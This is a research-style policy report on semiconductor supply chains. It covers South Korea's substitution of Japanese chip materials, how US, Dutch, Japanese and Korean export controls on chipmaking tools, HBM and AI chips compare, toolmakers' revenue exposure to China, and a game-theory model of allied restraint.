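South Korea's reliance on foreign suppliers has changed least for chipmaking equipment. The industry estimates that domestic firms supply about 20% of the country's equipment, compared with the 22% that the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, announced in 2011 (Kwon Dong-jun, 2026, *낮은 반도체 장비 국산화율…'공급망 위기'다*). Kwon puts the domestic share of materials at 30% to 50% and credits joint work between chipmakers and suppliers after 2019. Imports of Japanese chipmaking equipment rose by 44% in 2021,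 to $6.3 billion, far more than South Korea ever paid Japan for the three restricted materials.

### Was the programme worth the money?

The government's own evidence of success was mostly about research. Kim Bong-su reports in *Spent 1.3 Trillion on SoBuJang R&D* that by July 2021 the science ministry could cite 1,570 patents and 2,171 scientific papers from 1.3 trillion won of spending. These counts don't show whether chipmakers bought the resulting products.

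Academic critics judged the policy against the economist Dani Rodrik's ten principles for good industrial policy, such as clear measures of success, an end date for support, and agencies that learn from their mistakes, and found that it met none of them. The government backed whole sectors instead of specific activities, and once it called some products vital to national security, other industries asked for the same treatment, which helps explain why the number of items grew from 100 to 150. The president's office took control from the industry ministry at a time of strong anti-Japanese feeling, which left officials little room to drop weak projects. The number of "zombie" suppliers, whose profits did not cover their financing costs, doubled between 2019 and 2021.

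The zombie figure is less damning than it looks, because the pandemic hurt many firms in the same years. The complaint about measurement is better supported. In October 2026, *‘깜깜이’ 소부장 핵심전략기술, 지속적 확대에도 성과 확인 지표 전무* (Edaily, 2026) reported that the government was still extending its list of core technologies without any indicator of how self-sufficient South Korea was in each. The same month, *산업부, 소부장 개발 1조 지원했지만…10건 중 6건 매출 없어* (Kim Ha-young, 2026) reported figures from the lawmaker Jang Cheol-min on a programme that had received more than 1 trillion won. Six in ten of the projects that officials had classed as successful had produced no sales. Some failure is normal in research, but a material that no chipmaker has approved would be no use in an emergency.

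Cost is the strongest argument against the programme. The special account's budget was about $1.8 billion a year, while South Korea spent about $373 million on Japanese hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and polyimide film combined in 2020. The account also covered many other products, but they may not all have needed protection.

Defenders of this substitution can answer that it was meant as insurance, which is worth having even if incomplete. Professor Jeong estimated that South Korea had been paying 110 or 120 won for supplies that could have cost 100. On $373 million of imports, an extra 20% is about $75 million a year, which is little for an industry that accounts for a fifth of the country's exports. Partial substitution also weakens any future threat from Japan. Under Clayton and colleagues' cost formula, with Kim's elasticity, the fall in Japan's share of hydrogen fluoride from 42% to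 8% cuts the cost of losing Japan as a supplier from about 14% to 2%. The bigger gain is time, because a South Korean factory that has already approved Soulbrain's product no longer faces the months without a tested alternative that made Japan's licensing delays so alarming.

This reply works well for hydrogen fluoride and poorly for EUV photoresist. Japan's overall share of photoresist has fallen, but that reduces its power only if non-Japanese photoresist can do the same job, and for the newest chips it mostly cannot. The critics and the defenders are right about different materials, which is an argument for spending on fewer of them. Industry observers cited by SemiMedia make a related criticism, that the state preferred low-risk projects with high success rates and should now fund the difficult ones.

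### What made substitution fast or slow

South Korean chipmakers knew the risk of relying on Japanese suppliers long before 2019. Mizuho Bank thinks they had a list of vulnerable materials by 2011 at the latest, when the earthquake and tsunami in Japan interrupted supplies. They asked Japanese producers to manufacture in South Korea, but the producers feared that their technology would leak. The chipmakers also tried to add other suppliers. But testing a substitute meant stopping a production line that was earning money, and the Japanese product was good, so importing remained more efficient.

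Japan's rule immediately changed that calculation for every buyer. South Korea then made quick progress in replacing Japanese hydrogen fluoride because the main obstacle had been the chipmakers' unwillingness to test alternatives. Soulbrain could aim for a purity level that the whole industry understood, and Samsung had a reason to pay for the plant and try the product.

Photoresist is a mixture that its maker adjusts to the customer's process, and Japanese firms have 20 to 30 years of data and trust, according to the ZDNet report. Even a good substitute takes years to qualify for mass production. Chipmakers could also get EUV photoresist from Belgium and later from Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's South Korean plant, so they had less need to test a newcomer's product for years. Mizuho Bank suggests that Japan's hydrogen fluoride makers might have kept more of their sales if they too had expanded abroad.

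Chipmakers' reluctance to change a working recipe now protects the South Korean producers. In March 2023, the week after METI announced that bulk licences would return, Mizuho Bank predicted that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride would not recover. It reasoned that a chipmaker with a domestic product of equal purity has no reason to test the Japanese one again. It also judged that the Japanese firms might well have kept their sales without the 2019 rule.

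New suppliers have more chances to sell materials for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because HBM makers revise their materials as the stacks get taller. But each revision also makes the filling between the stacked chips harder to produce, and LG Chem has to win approval while Namics, the established supplier, is working on the next version.

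## Which chip controls do the allies share today, and where do they differ?

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all require licences to export advanced chipmaking machines, and their lists of machines overlap heavily. The American rules go further by naming particular Chinese factories, limiting the servicing of machines already installed there, and covering finished AI chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korea has mostly kept to internationally agreed lists, but American rules restrict what its firms can sell to China and what they can install in their own Chinese factories. The four governments have never published a joint agreement, so each can change its rules alone.

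### The first restrictions, 2018 to 2022

The earliest of these controls covered only EUV machines. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send one to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Netherlands let the licence lapse before ASML had shipped the machine. *Dutch semiconductor machine export restrictions to come into force in September*, an Associated Press report in The Independent, dates the Dutch ban on some of ASML's sales to China to 2019. The Netherlands needed no new law to block the sale, because EUV machines were already on the European Union's list of controlled goods and ASML could not export them without a licence.

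The United States acted on a much larger scale on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes American export rules, created new control categories for high-performance chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking machines. BIS also claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC could not supply China with processors that Nvidia was barred from selling.

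Two other parts of the package had no Dutch or Japanese equivalent. The first covers people. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires "U.S. persons" to have a licence before they support the development or production of certain chips in China. The requirement can apply even if they handle no American product, and it took effect within five days. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

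The second covers factories. BIS defined "advanced-node" chips as processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and newer, flash memory with 128 layers or more, and working memory (DRAM) with features of 18 nanometres or less. An exporter who knows that goods will go to a Chinese factory making such chips needs a licence for anything under BIS's authority, even an ordinary pump that is on no control list.

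In October 2023 BIS added more machines to its list and changed the performance limits for chips. It also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to several dozen other countries, to stop buyers from routing the chips to China.

### The understanding of January 2023

The October rules placed limits on American toolmakers that their foreign rivals did not face. When the United States introduced them, it made a request of Japan and the Netherlands, according to Nordot, a Japanese news platform. Officials of the three countries reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023, but none of the three published a text. The main public evidence of it is press reports and law firms' notes to clients. Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) refers to an earlier agreement by Japan and the Netherlands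 to restrict sales to China, while Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) mentions only "discussions" among the three countries.

Japan moved first, with rules that METI issued on 23 May 2023 and that took effect two months later. They added 23 types of machine to the control list. The International Energy Agency's policy database entry *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists 11 for depositing films, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The controls therefore cover much more than coater/developers, the machines in which Tokyo Electron is dominant.

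The Dutch order followed on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. The trade minister had announced it in a letter to parliament in March. It covered ASML's more advanced DUV machines and some deposition equipment of the kind made by another Dutch firm, ASM International. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) gives national security as the reason.

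Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch controls name China. The Japanese rules apply whatever the destination, according to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Dutch order covers every country outside the European Union. A rule that names no country is harder to attack at the WTO and gives China less of an excuse to retaliate. Japan had faced such a challenge in 2019, when its rule aimed openly at South Korea led to a formal complaint.

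In practice, Japan's rules favour some buyers. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but must go through the full procedure for each contract with a buyer in China. Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* describes the 42 as part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international grouping on exports of military and dual-use goods, but that cannot be quite right, since Taiwan is not a member.

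South Korea returned to Japan's white list of favoured export destinations two days before Japan's controls on chipmaking machines took effect, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023), a notice to the university's researchers. Japan, which had required individual licences for chip materials sold to South Korea in 2019, began in 2023 to require them for machines that South Korea's Chinese competitors wanted.

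### Later extensions

The Dutch government has widened its order twice. The order covered more types of DUV machine from 7 September 2024, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). This added two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, which the United States had already restricted by claiming authority over machines with American parts. The change therefore moved ASML's licence applications for these models to the Dutch government, and probably blocked few sales that the United States would have allowed.

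The second extension, from 1 April 2025, added measuring and inspection machines. Exporters then needed a licence for systems designed to find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller (van Gerven, 2025, *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*). ASML had recently said that the most advanced factories deal with defects below 10 nanometres, so the limit also covers machines some way behind the most advanced.

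The three governments have also coordinated on newer technologies. In 2024 Japan added items such as scanning electron microscopes and quantum computers to its export control list, and that September BIS published a rule "consistent with controls implemented by international partners" covering many of the same items.

The United States has usually restricted something first, and its allies have adopted part of the restriction later. Japan's machine rules came nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules came almost eleven months after. The inspection-machine rule of April 2025 took only four months. In each interval, Chinese factories could buy from the allies what American firms could no longer sell.

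### Memory, foreign machines and the exempt allies

On 2 December 2024 the United States issued its last large package of controls on chipmaking machines and memory. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts 140 additions to the Entity List, including chip factories and Chinese toolmakers. Nine of the additions and seven older entries are marked "Footnote 5", which means that anyone supplying them with a wide range of machines made outside the United States needs an American licence.

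A separate rule in the package applies to the most advanced foreign-made machines going anywhere in China. Both rules rest on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims broad jurisdiction, because a machine can be covered merely by containing a chip made with American tools.

BIS then exempted exporters in 33 countries from the American licence requirement. The list in its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) includes Japan, the Netherlands and most of the European Union, but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) attributes the exemption to the exempt governments' membership of export-control groupings such as Wassenaar and their authority to control the machines themselves. But South Korea also belongs to Wassenaar. It was more likely left out because it had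 not adopted its own version of the machine controls, since the rule also exempts exports of the most advanced machines from any country with equivalent restrictions.

South Korea is partly exempt from the American licensing rule for the 16 marked companies. Shipments to them from South Korea need an American licence for only one class of machine, and only if South Korea does not control that class as strictly as the United States does. Taiwanese exporters need a licence for a much longer list of items.

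The exemptions do not extend to memory. The same package created the first control on HBM sold separately, based on how much data a stack can move for its size:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area (square millimetres)

Memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs a licence for China. An HBM3 stack, the type used in many AI processors since 2022, moves 819 gigabytes per second and occupies roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 7.4. An ordinary DDR5 memory chip has a density well below 1. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit, so the rule covers all HBM but not the memory in phones and laptops. BIS limited density instead of total bandwidth so that nobody could avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

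By default, officials refuse applications for Chinese-owned buyers and approve those for foreign-owned companies operating in China. Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM in South Korea, but the rule still applies because they use American technology.

### How the four sets of rules compare

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Advanced lithography, deposition, etching, inspection and others; also foreign-made machines, with exemptions for 33 countries | EUV; most immersion DUV lithography; some deposition; measuring and inspection since April 2025 | 23 types added in 2023, across six process steps; further items since | Mainly items on the international lists |
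| Destinations | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | All countries outside the EU | All countries, with a simpler procedure for 42 | All countries, with a simpler procedure for trusted partners |
| Named Chinese fabs | Yes, through the Entity List; 16 entries face extra limits on foreign-made machines | None in the machine rules | None in the machine rules | None known |
| Servicing | American firms may not maintain restricted machines in advanced Chinese fabs without a licence | Broadly allowed, though officials may restrict it case by case | Broadly allowed, with the same caveat | No separate restriction known |
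| Memory | All HBM sold separately, including foreign-made HBM | No HBM control known | No HBM control known | No HBM control known; the US rule binds Samsung and SK Hynix |
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | National order under Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Foreign Trade Act, and a law protecting key industrial technology |

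The biggest differences between the United States and the two machine-making allies are in the rows on named fabs and servicing. The Dutch and Japanese rules depend on what the machine is. Exporters need a licence for a listed machine, but they can usually sell an unlisted one to any civilian factory, including one that makes advanced processors for Huawei. The American rules also depend on where the machine is going. An exporter can sell an older American etching machine to a Chinese factory that makes chips for washing machines, but needs a licence to sell it to one that makes advanced processors. This approach blocks more sales, and it also requires more work from exporters, who have to find out what their customers produce. In 2024, BIS gave them a list of warning signs, including an order from a factory joined by a bridge or corridor to one making advanced chips.

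Even when the allies' control lists include the same machine, their governments may treat an export application differently. None of these governments publishes its decisions on individual licences, so outsiders cannot tell how often Dutch or Japanese officials approve a sale that American officials would have refused.

Accounts conflict on how far the allies restrict the servicing of chipmaking machines in China. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a mid-2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the Netherlands and Japan let ASML and Tokyo Electron maintain machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, even machines they could no longer sell there, while the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are not allowed to. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from about the same time, says both governments have taken significant and often discreet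 steps to restrict what toolmakers supply to advanced Chinese factories and how they serve those factories. Both accounts may be true if officials have quietly blocked some spare parts or service visits without setting a general rule. Quiet refusals are easy to reverse and hard for an ally to check, which is part of why some members of the US Congress want to make the allies match American limits through the MATCH Act.

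Much modern equipment and software stops working unless the supplier renews a digital key. Since December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled exports of these keys in the same way as the products they unlock, so an American supplier cannot keep restricted design software running in China by sending a new key.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not do this

The Wassenaar Arrangement seems the natural place for joint controls. It began in 1996 and has 42 member states, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and most of Europe. It keeps a common list of sensitive civilian goods, which members write into their own laws.

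The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. Russia has had strong reason to block additions to the control list since 2022, when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Western countries responded with controls on chips for Russia. China is not a member, but Russia can object to controls aimed at China. The members also agreed at the start that the arrangement would not be directed against any state or group of states, which makes it an awkward basis for controls designed with one country in mind.

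The common list covers only part of what the three governments wanted to restrict. It includes any lithography machine that uses light of a shorter wavelength than 193 nanometres, which takes in EUV. Machines using 193 nanometres or more are on the list only if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less, according to a set formula:

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

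The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and in ASML's best DUV machines it is 1.35. The formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres, so the control does not cover these machines, although they can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation. In 2023 BIS changed the constant in its own version of the formula from 0.35 to 0.25, which lowered the result to 36 nanometres, and added a test of how accurately a machine lines up one layer with the next. BIS could change the American formula in a few months, whereas changing the Wassenaar formula required all 42 members to agree.

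Since 2023, Japan and the Netherlands have both imposed controls that Wassenaar has not agreed, although CSIS argues that they cannot. Japan amended a ministerial ordinance under its foreign exchange law. The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, as Hogan Lovells' *New Dutch export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* explains. CSIS is more convincing about how difficult national controls are. Each government has to justify them under its own law, accept the commercial damage and answer for them at home, without a common obligation to point to.

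During the Cold War, the Western allies had a stronger system, a committee called CoCom in which any member could veto another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. It closed in 1994. Wassenaar members only notify one another of certain exports and refusals, and the three-country understanding of 2023 also appears to include no veto. The United States has also reduced its part in Wassenaar. CSIS reports that BIS recently restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and lost experienced negotiators.

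### South Korea's two exposures

Because most HBM is South Korean, the American control on memory depends more on Samsung and SK Hynix than on any American company. South Korea has its own licensing law for strategic goods and requires companies to get government approval before transferring certain key technologies abroad. But BIS imposed the ban on selling HBM to Chinese buyers. This spared South Korea's government the decision and some of the blame in China, although it also let American officials decide which customers two of South Korea's largest firms could serve.

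South Korea is also exposed through its chipmakers' factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, in a factory it bought from Intel. Industry estimates have put Xi'an at around 40% of Samsung's flash output and Wuxi at around 40% of SK Hynix's working memory output. These factories need new machines and spare parts from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and many of their products meet the American definition of advanced chips.

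In October 2022 the United States gave both firms a one-year authorisation to keep bringing in equipment. A year later it made them "validated end users", a status with no fixed end date that lets a trusted factory receive listed goods without separate licences. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would withdraw the status at the end of the year, and it then granted approvals for 2026 only.

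CSIS also mentions one-year waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix import foreign DUV machines into China, but links them to a December 2025 Chinese rule that requires factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic makers. It does not make clear which government issued the waivers. They are probably the American approvals, though the companies may also have needed an exemption from the Chinese rule.

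The change resembles Japan's in 2019. The United States did not impose a ban, but it replaced a standing permission with one that officials can decline to renew. The 2019 dispute also affected the two firms' Chinese factories, because they received Japanese hydrogen fluoride through South Korea.

Unlike Japan in 2019, the United States gave months of notice, and its purpose was to limit chipmaking in China, not to punish South Korea. But chipmakers face a similar planning problem. They order machines a year or more ahead and expect to use them for a decade, and an annual approval gives them little assurance that they can.

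### American chip sales to China

The United States has loosened its limits on some finished chips while asking its allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened processor for the Chinese market, to fall below the American limits so that it could be sold there without a licence. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence, which effectively banned sales, but that summer it agreed to allow them again. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 to selected Chinese customers, on condition that the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS added a more flexible policy for reviewing such licences to its rules.

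BIS measures chips by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The 2023 rules set the main limit at 4,800. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. State Department under-secretary Jacob Helberg said in Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* that the department still takes part in reviewing every licence for advanced chips, including the H200.

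*Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, interprets the H200 decision as a "moving gap" policy, in which the United States sells China chips that a newer generation has already overtaken and the income helps Nvidia pay for the next one. Elcano estimates that American officials once wanted a lead of four to five years and now accept six to 18 months. It also describes the approval as a concession to Nvidia, a simpler explanation that is compatible with the first.

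Under the decision, Nvidia can ship South Korean HBM to a Chinese data centre inside an H200 if it has a licence, but SK Hynix cannot sell the same memory to Huawei. Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM, and the HBM control does not apply to memory already mounted beside a processor. There is a case for this difference, since HBM sold separately would help China produce its own AI chips and an H200 would not. But most of the profit on the permitted sale goes to Nvidia, an American company.

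### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one in another country, which until recently was a large gap in the controls. BIS moved to close it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

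According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means a total processing performance above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several small sites. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

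The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian firm can. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, and BIS is taking comments until January 2027.

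The United States did not need its allies' agreement for the rule, because nearly all advanced AI chips fall under American authority. The rule therefore also binds a Japanese or South Korean data centre that rents enough computing power to a Chinese customer. BIS also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had never enforced. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers and given 18 close partners, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, nearly unrestricted access to American chips.

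### Pax Silica

The newest attempt to bring the chip-supplying countries together is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, lists seven first signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. Thirty-five countries, perhaps including some of these, have signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

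Elcano counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders and describes Taiwan as a guest. It may have counted every full participant in the first meeting, whether or not they signed that day. The discrepancy matters because a grouping on chip supply without the Netherlands, home to ASML, or Taiwan, home to TSMC, would lack two of the most important chokepoints.

The Pax Silica declaration commits its signatories to very little. The copy published with Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) encourages partnerships in minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models, and supports reducing "excessive dependencies". In its only sentence on export controls, the signatories "understand the importance of" cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each country keeps its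 own policies. The declaration has no common list of goods, no duty to refuse a sale, no procedure for disputes and no penalty. Elcano calls it non-binding and finds no new instruments in it.

Practical projects have followed. At a meeting in June 2026, Helberg announced Pax Pass, a scheme for partners that ship valuable AI hardware through Panama, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Such schemes may make supply more reliable, and regular meetings give officials a place to raise problems early. But membership has not protected signatories from each other's controls. Singapore signed on the first day, and eleven months later the United States began to require chip licences for it and four other countries.

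Japan and South Korea are also founding members, but nothing in the declaration would stop Japan from repeating what it did in 2019. The closest thing to a guarantee is a promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the technologies of the AI economy, and each government decides for itself which partners it trusts.

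## What does restraint cost an allied supplier, and who fills the gap?

The largest Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have recently earned between a fifth and a third of their revenue in China. A government that restricts those sales therefore puts far more revenue at risk than Japan did in 2019, when its hydrogen fluoride makers lost roughly $64 million a year. The restrictions may also achieve little if other countries keep selling, because the buyer can order from them instead. American firms probably lost some sales this way after October 2022, though fewer than the headline figures suggest.

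### What toolmakers earn in China

ASML drew 27% of its 2025 revenue from China, according to CSIS, or about €8.8 billion of the €32.7 billion in ASML's annual report. TrendForce puts China's share of that year's system sales, which exclude servicing, at 33%. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expected China to provide about 20% of total sales in 2026.

The other toolmakers' shares of revenue from China have also fallen from their peaks. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) puts the 2024 shares at 44% for Tokyo Electron and 36% for both ASML and Applied Materials. *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (齐, 2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Tokyo Electron's share was down to 27% by the first quarter of 2026. Lam's share has fluctuated. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) puts it at 26% in the June quarter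 of 2026 and 35%, or $2.89 billion, in the following quarter.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gives the most detailed account of who bought the machines. The committee collected sales data from the five largest toolmakers, which together sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

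| Company | China's share of revenue, 2024 | Later figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 36% | 27% in 2025; about 20% expected in 2026 | Caixin Global, CSIS, TrendForce |
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | 34% in the year to March 2026; 27% in January–March 2026 | Caixin Global, Envalith, 齐 |
| Lam | 42% (derived) | 43% in July–September 2025; 35% in July–September 2026 | House Select Committee on the CCP, EconoTimes |
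| Applied Materials | 36% | no figure | Caixin Global |

ASML depends on China more for some product lines than its total revenue suggests. In 2024 Chinese customers bought 70% of the immersion DUV machines it sold and 64% of the older "dry" machines. They account for a much smaller share of revenue because they cannot buy EUV machines, which cost far more. A Dutch ban on all DUV sales to China would therefore eliminate most of ASML's unit sales of DUV machines.

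For Samsung and SK Hynix, the share of revenue from China is a poor measure of what a control might cost them, because much of the memory sold there is re-exported in phones and computers. Their larger risk is losing the yearly American approvals they need to keep their Chinese factories equipped.

For now, the American ban on selling HBM to Chinese buyers probably costs allied suppliers little. CSIS reports forecasts that data centres will take 70% of all memory chips in 2026, and that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter. Large cloud companies have signed long-term contracts at premium prices, so SK Hynix has other buyers for the HBM it cannot sell to Huawei.

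South Korean firms could even gain from export controls on other countries' chipmaking machines. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML equipment, and CSIS warns that cutting them off would raise memory prices further. Higher prices would hurt memory buyers but increase what Samsung and SK Hynix earn from each chip, while ASML would bear most of the loss.

### Who took the orders after 2022

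The House committee looked at equipment sales to Chinese companies that were already on an American restriction list at the time of purchase. American firms usually need a licence for such sales, while Tokyo Electron and ASML mostly do not. Between 2022 and 2024 these sales fell by 56% at the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, and more than tripled at Tokyo Electron and ASML. In 2024 they came to $786 million for the three American firms combined, $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron and $2.98 billion for ASML.

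The American firms' sales fell 56% to $786 million, which implies sales of about $1.8 billion in 2022 and a loss of about $1 billion. The two foreign firms' sales rose by at least $2.8 billion, nearly three times as much, so orders moving from American firms can explain only part of the increase.

Most of that increase was probably not backfill. ASML accounted for 71% of the two firms' 2024 sales to listed companies, and its main product is lithography machines, which no American firm makes. The committee is more concerned about Tokyo Electron because it competes directly with Applied Materials, Lam and KLA. Tokyo Electron sold the listed companies $1.23 billion in 2024, so its backfill there cannot have exceeded that amount, and it would have made some of those sales anyway. Smaller Japanese toolmakers such as Screen and Kokusai Electric may have added to the backfill, but the committee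 did not collect their figures.

The committee's counting method also inflates the increase, because the lists grew during the period. The US added the memory maker YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, for example. If Tokyo Electron sold YMTC the same amount before and after that date, only the later sales count, so the total rises even though no orders have shifted between suppliers.

American firms also filled part of the gap by selling to other Chinese buyers. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same year, its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suggests that new companies were replacing the listed ones, and that Lam could supply them freely until the United States listed them too, many of them in December 2024. By this wider count, American and foreign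 firms relied on these customers to a similar degree in 2024, for 20% of worldwide revenue at two American toolmakers and 19% at ASML and Tokyo Electron.

American officials also licensed many sales to listed companies. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply the Chinese foundry SMIC or its affiliates, of which BIS approved 110 and refused 22. Another applied for 66 and received 39. The licences were very likely for older equipment, as the committee says, but Dutch and Japanese officials could fairly say that the United States had not stopped selling to SMIC either.

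The committee wants tighter controls, and outsiders cannot check the company data it used. Its main finding is still plausible, because it is in the direction we would expect from the difference in rules. The backfill's size is much less certain than its existence. In early figures for 2025, Tokyo Electron and ASML sold somewhat less to listed companies than in 2024, though more than in 2022.

Since then, Chinese toolmakers have become the main rivals for these orders. Total China sales by Japan's five biggest toolmakers fell by 10% to 12% in the year to March 2026, to 1.47 trillion yen, the first fall on record. Sales by the three that make wafer-processing machines fell by almost 20%. 齐 reports that China's overall market for chipmaking equipment nevertheless held steady at $49.3 billion in 2025, and that Chinese firms supplied 21% of wafer-processing machines by value, up from 10% in 2021.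 An ally that refuses to backfill may therefore leave the order to a Chinese firm instead of an American one.

### Why each supplier prefers to sell

Joint restraint is hard to start even when both allies would benefit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two allied countries each have one supplier that sells 10 a year to a rival state. If both countries stop the sales, each gains security worth 12. If only one stops, the rival can still buy most of what it needs, so each ally gains security worth only 3. The supplier that keeps selling also picks up 6 of the other's lost sales.

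The table shows what one country gets, adding its sales and its security together.

| | The other country stops | The other country sells |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12 | 3 |
| Sell | 10 + 6 + 3 = 19 | 10 |
| Sell, with a penalty of 8 for selling alone | 19 − 8 = 11 | 10 |

Without the penalty, each country gets 7 more by selling than by stopping, whatever the other does. Both therefore sell and get 10, although both would get 12 if they stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when both governments care about security and neither is greedy, since each can see that its own restraint achieves little if the other sells.

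A penalty of 8 on a country that sells while the other stops cuts its payoff from 19 to 11, which is less than the 12 it gets if it stops too. Once both have stopped, neither gains by selling again.

But the penalty does not ensure that they stop in the first place. If one country expects the other to sell, it still gets 10 by selling and only 3 by stopping. Both selling is therefore as stable as both stopping, and the outcome depends on what each expects. If p is the probability that the other country stops, stopping is the better choice only when:

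12p + 3(1 − p) > 11p + 10(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 7/8, so each government has to be more than 87.5% sure that the other will also restrain sales. A larger penalty lowers that threshold. With a penalty of 15, a lone seller gets 4, and each government has to be only about 47% sure.

Governments that deal with each other year after year might keep up restraint without a penalty. Suppose each withholds sales until the other cheats, then resumes selling permanently. A government that cheats gets 19 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, instead of 12 every year. Restraint is the better choice if each government values next year's result at least 7/9 (about 78%) as much as this year's. The threat works only if governments can detect cheating quickly, but none of the allies publishes its licensing decisions.

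The example assumes that the two countries have equal sales and value security equally, but real allies differ on both. It best fits the market for etching and deposition machines, where Tokyo Electron competes with Lam and Applied Materials. In October 2022 the United States put itself in the weakest position in the table by stopping sales months before Japan and the Netherlands did.

A sole supplier has no backfill problem, because the buyer cannot get the product elsewhere, but it bears the whole cost of stopping. With the same invented numbers, a sole supplier would make all 20 of the sales, and stopping would give each of the two allies security worth 12. The supplier's country would lose 8 by stopping (12 instead of 20), while its ally would gain 12 without losing any sales. The alliance would gain 4 overall, but the supplier's country would refuse unless its ally paid it at least 8,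 and the ally would pay no more than 12.

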